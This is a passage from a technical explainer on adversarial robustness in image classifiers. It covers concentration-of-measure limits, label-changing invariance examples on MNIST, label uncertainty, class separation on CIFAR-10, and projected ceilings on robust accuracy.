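4. No other shape keeps the errors farther away. In 1977, Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved that, of all sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point.

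In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The theorem itself leaves out the constant factor, but this curve closely matched the average distance to actual caps when Gilmer and colleagues measured it on a million random points.

| Share of the sphere mislabelled | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
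|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.048 |

Small gains in distance require large cuts in the error rate. In 500 dimensions, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 per cent to below 2 in a million before the average distance could double.

The proof makes no assumption about how F works. Gilmer and colleagues tested the limit on 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. They conclude that, on this dataset, the only way to make a classifier substantially more robust is to reduce its ordinary errors.

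The theorem does not fully explain the distance of 0.18. At an error rate below 3 in 10 million, a cap of errors could be 0.22 or more away on average, so the network's errors were closer than the geometry required. The theorem also places no limit on a classifier without errors, such as the rule that measures length.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims that a different method learns a near-perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. Two inner points are thus about 1.41 apart, while an inner and an outer point are about 1.64 apart, so the method can use a new point's distances to known points to tell which sphere it is on.

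### The same limit for yes/no features

Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar limit for inputs made up of n on/off features, with all combinations equally likely. If a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of inputs and n is large, flipping about 1.17√n features is enough to reach a mislabelled input from half of all inputs. With 1,000 features, this is about 37 flips.

A random string of 1,000 features has 500 switched on, on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8. About 1 per cent of strings have fewer than 463 on. If F is wrong on exactly these strings, an attacker who starts from a string with 500 on must switch off about 37 features to reach an error. Half of all strings have 500 or fewer on, so half are within about 37 flips of an error. Harper and Nigmatullin proved in the 1960s that, among sets of the same size, sets of this form grow the least when we add all strings within a given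 number of flips. Any other set of errors of the same size is therefore within about 37 flips of at least as many strings.

About 74 flips bring 99 per cent of inputs within reach of an error. These figures are approximations for large n. Diochnos and colleagues prove somewhat weaker limits that hold for every n, which are 48 and 96 flips for 1,000 features. The number of flips grows more slowly than the number of features, so an attacker has to change 3.7 per cent of 1,000 features but only 0.37 per cent of 100,000.

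This limit uses the error-region test, and flipping features may change the true label. Some of the nearest errors may be invariance examples, as nearly all of them were for the ten-feature rule. The search on the spheres rules out invariance examples.

Both limits depend on concentration of measure. A space is concentrated if most of its points lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar and colleagues extend the argument to every such space. First, if the errors hold a small but fixed share of the probability, at least half of the space must lie close to them. Second, concentration implies that almost all the remaining points lie close to that half, and so fairly close to an error. The result covers any inputs with n independent features, where changing about √n features is enough to reach an error from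 almost any input. The paper leaves open whether images form a concentrated space.

### Are real images concentrated?

Neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other, and images are not spread evenly in all directions as points on a sphere are. Gilmer and colleagues therefore tested whether their argument applied to MNIST. They found the direction in which the digits vary most and imagined a classifier that was wrong on every image beyond a certain point in that direction. This error set contained 1 per cent of the test images, but the average L2 distance from an image to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance from an image to an error was 1.3.

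So the geometry of MNIST would allow errors to be about five times as far away. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues came much closer to this, with an estimated average distance of 5.0, but its error rate was 1.4 per cent. The true distance may be smaller, since attacks can miss the nearest errors. Still, the network appeared far more robust even though it made more errors on ordinary images. On the spheres, the limit would rule out this combination for networks already close to it.

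Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general way to measure concentration from a sample of images in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains at least a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when we add every image within ε of it. If even the region that grew least came to include nearly all images, no classifier that misclassifies that share of images could be robust. For L∞ distances, they drew boxes around dense clusters of training images, took everything outside the boxes as the region, and measured its growth on separate test images.

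On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found a region that grew from 5.94 to 18.13 per cent of the images. They also looked for a region close in size to the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, to make the comparison fairer. That region grew from 14.22 to 29.21 per cent, whereas attacks raised the network's error rate from 12.70 to 52.96 per cent, so concentration could account for only part of the network's errors under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, the corresponding network seemed close to the limit: its error rate under attack was 10.70 per cent, and the region grew to 8.28 per cent.

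This apparent closeness came from a weak search. Any region a search finds proves that growth that slow is possible, but a better search may find one that grows less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used regions with a single flat boundary. They first tested this method and the earlier one on artificial data from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, where the smallest possible region after growth covers 25.95 per cent. Their method gave 26.37 per cent and the earlier method gave 89.75 per cent. The difference was also large on images.

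| Images and L∞ radius | Growth found in 2019 | Growth found with a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.3 | 6.13% to 17.46% | 5.24% to 8.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at the standard radius, a classifier could thus be wrong on about 5 per cent of photographs while only about 6 per cent were near an error. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these datasets. Nobody has trained a classifier that does this well, and we cannot tell from the measurement whether anyone could.

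The comparison with trained networks also applies the error-region test to the regions but the corrupted-instance test to the networks under attack. It therefore assumes that perturbations preserve the true label, which is safer to assume for photographs at 8/255 than for digits at 0.3.

Some theorists have suggested that concentration might still apply to images. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), Dohmatob proved that adversarial examples are inevitable for a broad family of distributions and proposed that MNIST may behave the same way. The growth from 1.25 to 1.75 per cent is hard to reconcile with that proposal, at least for L∞ changes of up to 0.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because images may lie near a structured surface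 with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

### Adding the labels back

Measurements of concentration use only the positions of the images, so shuffling the labels would not change them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that this makes the limits unrealistic. They consider two classes that form overlapping clouds, with the true boundary halfway between them. The region that grows least lies at the far end of one cloud, where every input is easy to classify, but a trained classifier is much more likely to make its errors near the boundary.

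They therefore looked only at regions where people find the images about as ambiguous as those that robust classifiers get wrong. CIFAR-10H, a set of human judgements, records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Zhang and Evans define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share choosing the dataset's label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

If 60 per cent of people agree with the dataset that an image is a cat and 30 per cent call it a dog, the image's uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The average uncertainty is below 0.1 for all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that leading robust classifiers mislabel.

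When they required an average uncertainty of at least 0.17, the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from about 90 to about 82 per cent for classifiers with an ordinary error rate of at least 8 per cent. The best classifier at the time reached 66 per cent. Ambiguous images thus explain some of the gap that concentration leaves, but 16 percentage points of it remain.

The leading classifier in the 2026 tabulation has since narrowed the difference to about 7 points, but it also makes fewer ordinary errors, so its own limit would be somewhat higher. The 82 per cent figure is uncertain because the search that produced it may have missed a better region, and because it depends on a threshold based on the errors of existing classifiers. A classifier whose errors fell on less ambiguous images could exceed 82 per cent.

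## Handwritten digits whose true label changes inside the neighbourhood

A formula gives the true label of every altered input on the two spheres, but only people can supply it for MNIST digits. Researchers usually assume in their tests that a digit keeps its true label when every pixel changes by up to 0.3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues checked this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by trying to turn digits into other digits within the permitted distance and then asking people what they saw.

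### A ground truth that may answer "not a digit"

Their ground truth f, which they call an oracle, labels any image as one of the ten digits or as ⊥, meaning that people would not call it a digit. The classifier F must always output a digit, but it only has to match f where f also outputs a digit. This requirement covers images that would never occur in the dataset, such as altered digits.

For an image x that F labels correctly, z is an invariance example if

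- z is within ε of x,
- F(z) = F(x), and
- f(z) is a digit other than f(x).

An image of a 3 that has been turned into noise is therefore not an invariance example, even if F still labels it as a 3. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large image changes that leave a model's label the same, and notes that the two papers behind this kind of attack did not measure how people's answers differ from the model's.

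Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x another valid label:

ε*(x) = min { ‖r‖ : f(x + r) is neither f(x) nor ⊥ }.

In the one-pixel example, where the true label switches from "dark" to "bright" at 0.5, ε*(0.4) is 0.1 and ε*(0.2) is 0.3. If nobody could classify a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, ε*(0.2) would rise to 0.4, because an attacker would have to raise the brightness to 0.6 to reach the label "bright".

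### A radius that is too small and too large

Suppose F is robust at 0.4 for a radius just below 0.1. F then outputs "dark" from about 0.3 to 0.5, but it may still be too sensitive and output "bright" at 0.2, where the true label is "dark". A radius of 0.2 would prevent this error, but it would force F to output "dark" up to 0.6, even though the true label is "bright" from 0.5 onwards. No radius around 0.4 avoids both errors, because the dark input 0.2 is farther from 0.4 than the nearest bright input, 0.5.

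Here we could add a pure input at 0.2 and keep the radius small. We cannot do the same for pictures, because nobody has a pure input close to every recognisable version of a digit.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "misaligned" with the ground truth if some input with the same label as x is at least as far from x as some input with a different label. Pixel distances are misaligned for photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture, which changed the picture by an L2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size across the whole picture was imperceptible, so any L2 radius that includes the noisy picture also includes the pineapple. The same problem arises in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

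### Drawing another digit within the limit

Given a test digit x, the automated attack takes the training images with other labels, rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants them and resizes them, then picks the result closest to x. It does not use any classifier. It relies on the assumption that a slightly rotated or shifted 5 is still a 5.

For L∞ changes, the attack moves each pixel of x towards the chosen image by at most ε. For L0 changes, it groups the pixels that differ substantially into clusters and tries copying only some of the clusters. For instance, erasing part of an 8 may be enough to turn it into a 3, and copying the other differences would make the change larger. A generative model scores how plausible each candidate looks. The successful L0 changes altered an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

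Tramèr and colleagues generated 100 examples automatically for each type of change. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label.

| Permitted change | Label changed, automated examples | Label changed, hand-made examples |
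|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L0, about 25 pixels | 55% | not reported |

The changes to the digits, not careless labelling, explain these results. All participants agreed on the labels of 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two.

Two of the automated rates, 55 and 21 per cent, may be higher than the 70 per cent rule would give. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, which describes an earlier version of the experiment, has the same rates in a table, but its text reports that people agreed on a new label for only 48 and 14 of the 100 images. The higher figures probably include every image for which the most common answer was a new digit. In the 2020 text, the L0 counts are 55 changed, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement, which add up to 107 even though there were only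 100 images. With 48 instead of 55, they add up to 100.

So label preservation fails for between a seventh and a quarter of the digits at 0.3, the standard MNIST radius, and for most at 0.4. These figures are lower bounds, because a more skilful artist might have changed the labels of more digits.

### What the classifiers answered

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers. For each classifier, the table shows how often it agreed with people on these images, alongside its ordinary robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct.

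| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS, which models each digit separately | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a version for black-and-white images | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Network adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The classifiers with the highest robust accuracy agreed least with people's labels. In most cases, agreement was lower at a perturbation size of 0.3 than at 0.4, because a smaller change that alters the digit people see is less likely to also change the classifier's answer.

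The samples are small. At 0.3, only 21 images had changed their label, so 33 per cent is 7 images. In the 2019 version of the experiment, the undefended network also scored 0 per cent at 0.3, so the contrast at that radius depends on the choice of undefended network.

Networks trained at different radii give better evidence. They agreed with people less often as the training radius rose from 0 to 0.4, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6 per cent at 0.3, yet it was more vulnerable than the undefended network to invariance examples of that size. Its excessive invariance therefore extended further beyond the training radius than its robustness did.

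### A correct proof and a false conclusion

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee how a network will label every image in a neighbourhood, but certification can. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an MNIST network and proved that, for 87 per cent of test images, it gives every image within L∞ distance 0.4 the original's correct label.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including those that had not changed people's answers. It gave the original image's label for 96 per cent of them, which is consistent with the proof, but agreed with the label people now gave for only 63 per cent (60 per cent in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

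A classifier that never changed its answer would score almost the same. People gave 37 of the 100 automated examples a new label, so a classifier that always repeats the original label can be right on at most 63. For the hand-made examples, where 88 per cent of the labels changed, the limit is 12 per cent. A network with a certified accuracy of 100 per cent at 0.4 could therefore do no better than this one did.

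The proof is correct, but it shows that F classifies altered digits correctly only under the assumption that f(z) = f(x). This assumption is about how people read the digits, so no verifier can check it by examining the network. If people read some z in the neighbourhood as a different digit from x, the certificate proves that F is wrong at z.

Tramèr and colleagues do not calculate how often this happens, but we can estimate it. If the hand-altered digits are typical, about 88 per cent of test images have a valid image of a different digit within 0.4. Since 87 per cent of test images are certified, at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75 per cent must be both certified and within 0.4 of an image that F mislabels. The 88 per cent figure comes from only 50 hand-made examples, so it is uncertain by about 9 points either way.

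### The grey image

If the radius is large enough, an attacker can erase the original digit. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 10 per cent for ten classes of similar size.

People would call the grey square "not a digit", so no digit label is correct for it. To pass a test at this radius, a classifier would have to recover information that the image no longer contains.

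A classifier that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 can keep its full accuracy on pure black-and-white images when ε is just below 0.5. At ε = 0.49, white pixels stay at 0.51 or above and black pixels at 0.49 or below, so rounding restores the original image.

A person may see a different digit in the same image. An attacker can raise the black background to ε, lower the white strokes to 1 − ε, and leave some background pixels black so that they form a new digit. The old digit then differs from the background by 1 − 2ε and the new one by ε, except where the two overlap.

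| ε | Contrast of the old digit | Contrast of the new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The new digit has the stronger contrast once ε exceeds one third. This calculation is not from the paper, and the hand-made examples may not have used this method. But one third lies between the radius at which hand-made changes succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the radius at which they succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

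### Could a better distance solve the problem?

If pixel distances cause the trouble, we might look for a distance that follows human labels. Wang, Gao and Qi had proposed this in 2016. In the later version of their paper, Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, split the ground truth into two steps. A function g extracts the features that matter for the task, and a simple rule turns those features into a label. Someone deciding whether a picture shows a 0, for instance, ignores the background pixels. The distance between two images is then the distance between their features, and z is an adversarial example for x if

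F(z) ≠ F(x), d(g(x), g(z)) < δ, and f(z) = f(x).

They point out that most earlier definitions left out the last condition because of an unstated assumption that f is continuous almost everywhere, so that a small change practically never alters the true label. Continuity almost everywhere does not guarantee this when δ is fixed in advance. In the one-pixel example, f is continuous everywhere except at 0.5, but many pairs of points less than 0.1 apart lie on opposite sides of 0.5.

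Wang, Gao and Qi also anticipate the main objection, which is that we would hardly need to train a classifier if we could easily model the oracle. They reply that some tasks have a usable oracle. For example, one can reliably but slowly check whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and watching what it does. For images, they point to the human visual system, which does not provide a formula for g.

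Tramèr and colleagues state the objection as a lemma. They call a distance aligned with f if, for every x, every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. The following argument shows that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Store one labelled example of each class, which means ten images for MNIST.
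2. Given a new digit z, find the stored example nearest to it and return that example's label.
3. One stored example has the same true label as z. By alignment, it is closer to z than the other nine, so the answer is correct.
4. Conversely, suppose we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. This distance is aligned.

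With the distance in step 4, the neighbourhood of an image at any radius below 1 is its entire class. Being robust around one correctly labelled example per class then means labelling every image correctly, so robustness is no longer a separate goal from accuracy.

The lemma still allows useful improvements. Alignment is a strict requirement, since every 7, with or without a crossbar, must be closer to every other 7 than to any 1. A distance that was right for most small changes would already allow a better test than L∞. But a distance learned from data can have errors, just as a classifier can. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that the perceptual distances computed by neural networks are themselves vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

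### Why overly robust classifiers score well on test data

The certified network makes few errors on ordinary test images even though it ignores real differences between digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was made.

A network can give every image within L∞ distance ε of a training image that training image's label only if training images with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the image halfway between two of them would lie in both neighbourhoods and need both labels. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost black-and-white, so most pairs with different labels are far enough apart. The dataset has no half-erased strokes or faint additions, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not include their altered digits.

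Test images come from the same process as the training images, so they share its regularities. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts 8s fairly well within MNIST, though it is presumably a weak predictor for digits in general. L∞ changes of 0.4 do not destroy this signal. Tramèr and colleagues call such a property an overly robust feature.

They illustrate the effect with an artificial problem. Each input has a feature x₁, which is +½ or −½ with equal probability, and the true label is its sign. A second feature x₂ is +1 or −1. In the full population, x₂ matches the sign of x₁ only slightly more than half the time, but whoever collected the dataset discarded unusual cases, so in the dataset it matches 99.5 per cent of the time. (The original version also has many weak features and a few wrong labels.) We can compare two classifiers on this dataset at an L∞ radius of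 0.99.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, original label | Share of inputs with no error in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ (the truth) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

Changes smaller than 1 cannot reverse the sign of x₂, so they never change the second classifier's answer. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label, which makes that answer wrong. Someone who chose between the two classifiers by robust accuracy would pick the wrong one, and neither the training set nor the test set would reveal the mistake.

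The weak features in the original version cause the opposite failure. Each carries a little information about the label, so the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy uses them all, and an attacker can reverse its prediction by shifting each one a tiny amount.

If we know that a feature should not affect the label, we can vary it at random during training. Tramèr and colleagues did this by rotating and shifting digits before adding the L∞ changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on invariance examples, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than an undefended network.

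### Where the idea came from

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced invariance examples with no limit on distance. They built an invertible network, one that loses no information about the image until its last step. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, uses some of them as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. On ImageNet, all 1,000 output probabilities matched those of the first image. A gradient search produced approximately the same effect in an ordinary network.

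They blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding some features that predict the label but not for using all the relevant ones. If a digit classifier already recognises a 7 from its top stroke, also using the stem reduces the loss very little.

Jacobsen and colleagues' definition can refer to any layer of the network. If we apply it only to the final label, it needs a limit on distance, because otherwise any 8 that F mistakes for a 3 would be an invariance example for every 3 in the dataset. They observe that, without a limit, the same image can count as either kind of adversarial example, depending on the starting image. The 8 mistaken for a 3 is an invariance example if we start from a 3, but a sensitivity example if we start from an 8 that F labels correctly.

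Training also affects invariance in the inner layers differently from invariance in the final label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others in which different-looking images with nearly the same scores were harder to find for robust networks. This is consistent with the MNIST results, because two images can have quite different scores and still get the same label.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

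Choosing a radius smaller than 0.3 or 0.4 to preserve labels reduces the problem without removing it, because the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at small radii were already more invariant than an undefended one. They agree, however, that researchers should choose radii more carefully. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved robustness at large radii, and in 2020 they predicted that other datasets would show the same effect once networks became robust enough.

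Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) independently repeated part of the MNIST experiment in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, then tried to fix the problem through training. They tested each network on 100 hand-made invariance examples from the earlier work, using human labels as the correct ones, and on 100 ordinary adversarial examples with a perturbation size of 0.3.

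| Training | Untouched test images | Ordinary adversarial examples | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training again lowered agreement with people. Training on both kinds of example at once recovered more than half of the lost agreement and kept most of the robustness, so the trade-off is less severe than the 2020 results alone suggest. But no network was best on both kinds.

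The labels for this training had to come from people because Rauter and colleagues found that the attack's own labels, which it takes from its starting inputs, are unreliable. When they trained the standard network on 500 examples with these labels, its accuracy on untouched images fell to 7.9 per cent, compared with 95.0 per cent when ten volunteers supplied the labels.

### A separate radius for each image

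*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* already suggested that one radius might not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A 4 with a nearly closed top, for example, needs a smaller radius ε*(x) than a round 0.

Several recent training methods vary the radius, but for a different reason. *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* (2025) sets it for each image and training step, partly from an estimate of the image's distance from the classifier's decision boundary. *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training* (2025) learns the radius as a function of three signals, including the size of the gradient. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026) argues against a fixed radius because networks differ in capacity and change during training, so it adapts the attack to the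 network instead of the image.

ε*(x) depends on where people change their answer, so the distance to F's boundary cannot replace it. If F wrongly treats a whole region of 5s as 3s, a nearby 3 is far from F's boundary, and a method that gives a larger radius to images farther from the boundary would reinforce the error. Li and Spratling (2025) report training images that a network still classified correctly after changes of about 30 times the permitted size. If the permitted size is 8/255, these changes reach about 240/255, nearly the full range of a pixel, and the original label may no longer be right. Li and Spratling describe the robustness of such images as "disordered" and conclude that training should not treat all images equally.

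Muthukumar and colleagues base the permitted changes on the true labels. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and write g(x, u) for the distance one can move before that happens. The threat of a change r is

max over unsafe u of max(r·u, 0) / g(x, u),

where r·u is the part of r that points along u. Suppose a 4 has only one unsafe direction and becomes a 9 after 2 units. A change of 1 unit in that direction has a threat of 0.5, while a change of 10 units at right angles to it has a threat of 0. In their ImageNet example, noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation all change some pixel value by 240/255 but leave a rose hip recognisable. A fourth change of the same L∞ size turns it into something else, and gets a higher threat.

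If the values of g are exact, every change that alters the true label has a threat of at least 1. Such a change r points in an unsafe direction, and the label changes at distance ‖r‖ or sooner, so the fraction for that direction is at least 1. Keeping the threat below 1 therefore guarantees that the true label stays the same. But computing g exactly requires knowing f everywhere, which is the difficulty described in the lemma about distances. Muthukumar and colleagues instead estimate the unsafe directions from training images with other labels, so the guarantee depends on how well those images represent the other classes.

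A single radius for all images remains common. *SORA* (2026), a fast adversarial training method, was tested on CIFAR-10 with one radius per run. Raising the radius from 4/255 to 16/255 cut accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.85 to 67.66 per cent.

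## Small colour photographs at the standard perturbation size

The most common test of robustness uses CIFAR-10 photographs and an L∞ radius of 8/255, so each colour value may change by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. Two results about this setting seem to conflict. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart differently labelled photographs are and concluded that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent and estimated that people do no better on the attacked photographs.

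### How far apart are the classes?

Yang and colleagues call a set of labelled images r-separated if any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart. In each of four datasets, they looked for the closest pair of images with different labels, first among the training images and then between test and training images. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs in nine classes).

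| Dataset | Usual radius ε, according to the paper | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

If the value in the last column is above 2, neighbourhoods of radius ε around two differently labelled images cannot overlap. The closest differently labelled training photographs in CIFAR-10 are 54 grey levels apart, so neighbourhoods with a radius of eight levels leave a gap of 38 between them. The MNIST row uses a radius of 0.1, a third of the usual 0.3. The closest differently labelled training digits are 0.737 apart, so their neighbourhoods would still be separate at 0.3 but would overlap at 0.4.

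The figures for two datasets leave out a few images. One SVHN picture appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, so the true minimum distance is zero. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image, three of the 73,257 training images in total. In Restricted ImageNet they removed three pairs of duplicates, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. They mention no removals for CIFAR-10.

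The L∞ distance between two photographs is the largest difference across their 3,072 values. Unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one value, so large distances are unsurprising. The labels do have some effect, because the smallest distances shrank when Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random.

### A classifier that is accurate and robust on separated data

Yang and colleagues then describe a classifier that makes no mistakes on r-separated data, even under attack. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and outputs the class with the smallest distance. The proof is essentially the one Eykholt and colleagues give for their 2ε theorem, with whole classes in place of a list of pure inputs. If z is within 8 grey levels of a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog, every member of another class is at least 54 levels from that photograph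 and so at least 54 − 8 = 46 levels from z. The classifier therefore labels z a frog, and the same reasoning works for any radius below 27 levels, more than three times the standard one. Yang and colleagues also divide each distance by r to get a score that changes by at most 1/r for each unit the input moves. They take this as a reason to train networks whose scores change slowly around the data.

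As with the 2ε theorem, storing only the training images does not guarantee that new photographs are classified correctly. A new frog photograph might lie 60 levels from the nearest training frog and 56 from the nearest training truck, and the classifier would call it a truck. The measurements do not rule this out, because they cover only distances between images of different classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not imply perfect accuracy or robustness on all future photographs, but they argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

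They also trained networks with access to the test images, to find out whether an ordinary neural network could represent such a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly labelled 100 per cent of untouched test images and 99.99 per cent under attack. This result does not measure performance on new photographs, but it shows that standard networks are flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on these images.

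Networks that had not seen the test images did much worse. In the same paper, adversarial training gave a CIFAR-10 network about 93 per cent robust accuracy on its training images but only 43.51 per cent on test images. TRADES, a method that also penalises differences between a network's outputs at x and z, reached 48.58 per cent on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised this to 52.32 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes a similar view and stresses the amount of training data.

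The trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists in practice. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs.

### The record in 2026

The public ranking of Croce and colleagues shows how slowly robust accuracy at 8/255 has risen.

| Publication of the classifier | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on untouched images |
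|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The last row is the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which still held first place in May 2026 with 73.71 per cent. MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, is second. RobustBench lists it at 75.28 per cent under its four standard attacks, the figure in Bunzel's table, but a stronger attack, of the kind used against rounding, cut this to 73.10 per cent.

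The ranking accepts only classifiers that respond to small input changes, always give the same answer for the same image and do not run an optimisation procedure on each image. Croce and colleagues exclude other designs because they often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier more robust.

### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic photographs, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss L on attacked test images. For synthetic photographs as good as real ones, it reduces to

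L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fitted value of E was 0.48. To turn a loss into an accuracy, they used a straight line fitted to their results, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives 89.8 per cent for a loss of 0.48.

The exact ceiling depends on the formula. A second formula that treats image quality differently gave E = 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8 per cent. For one of the best existing image generators, the first formula gives a lower ceiling of about 84 per cent. All three figures are well beyond the data, because no network in the experiments had reached 80 per cent.

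Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90 per cent would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced processors. Training their record network took a little over 10^21 operations. They conclude that better training methods and network designs are needed, because scaling up the current ones would require too much computation.

The remaining errors might come from the networks, the training method, or some attacked photographs that no longer match their labels, and a fitted constant does not identify the cause. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the last possibility by asking people what the photographs showed.

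### Three people and 2,629 photographs

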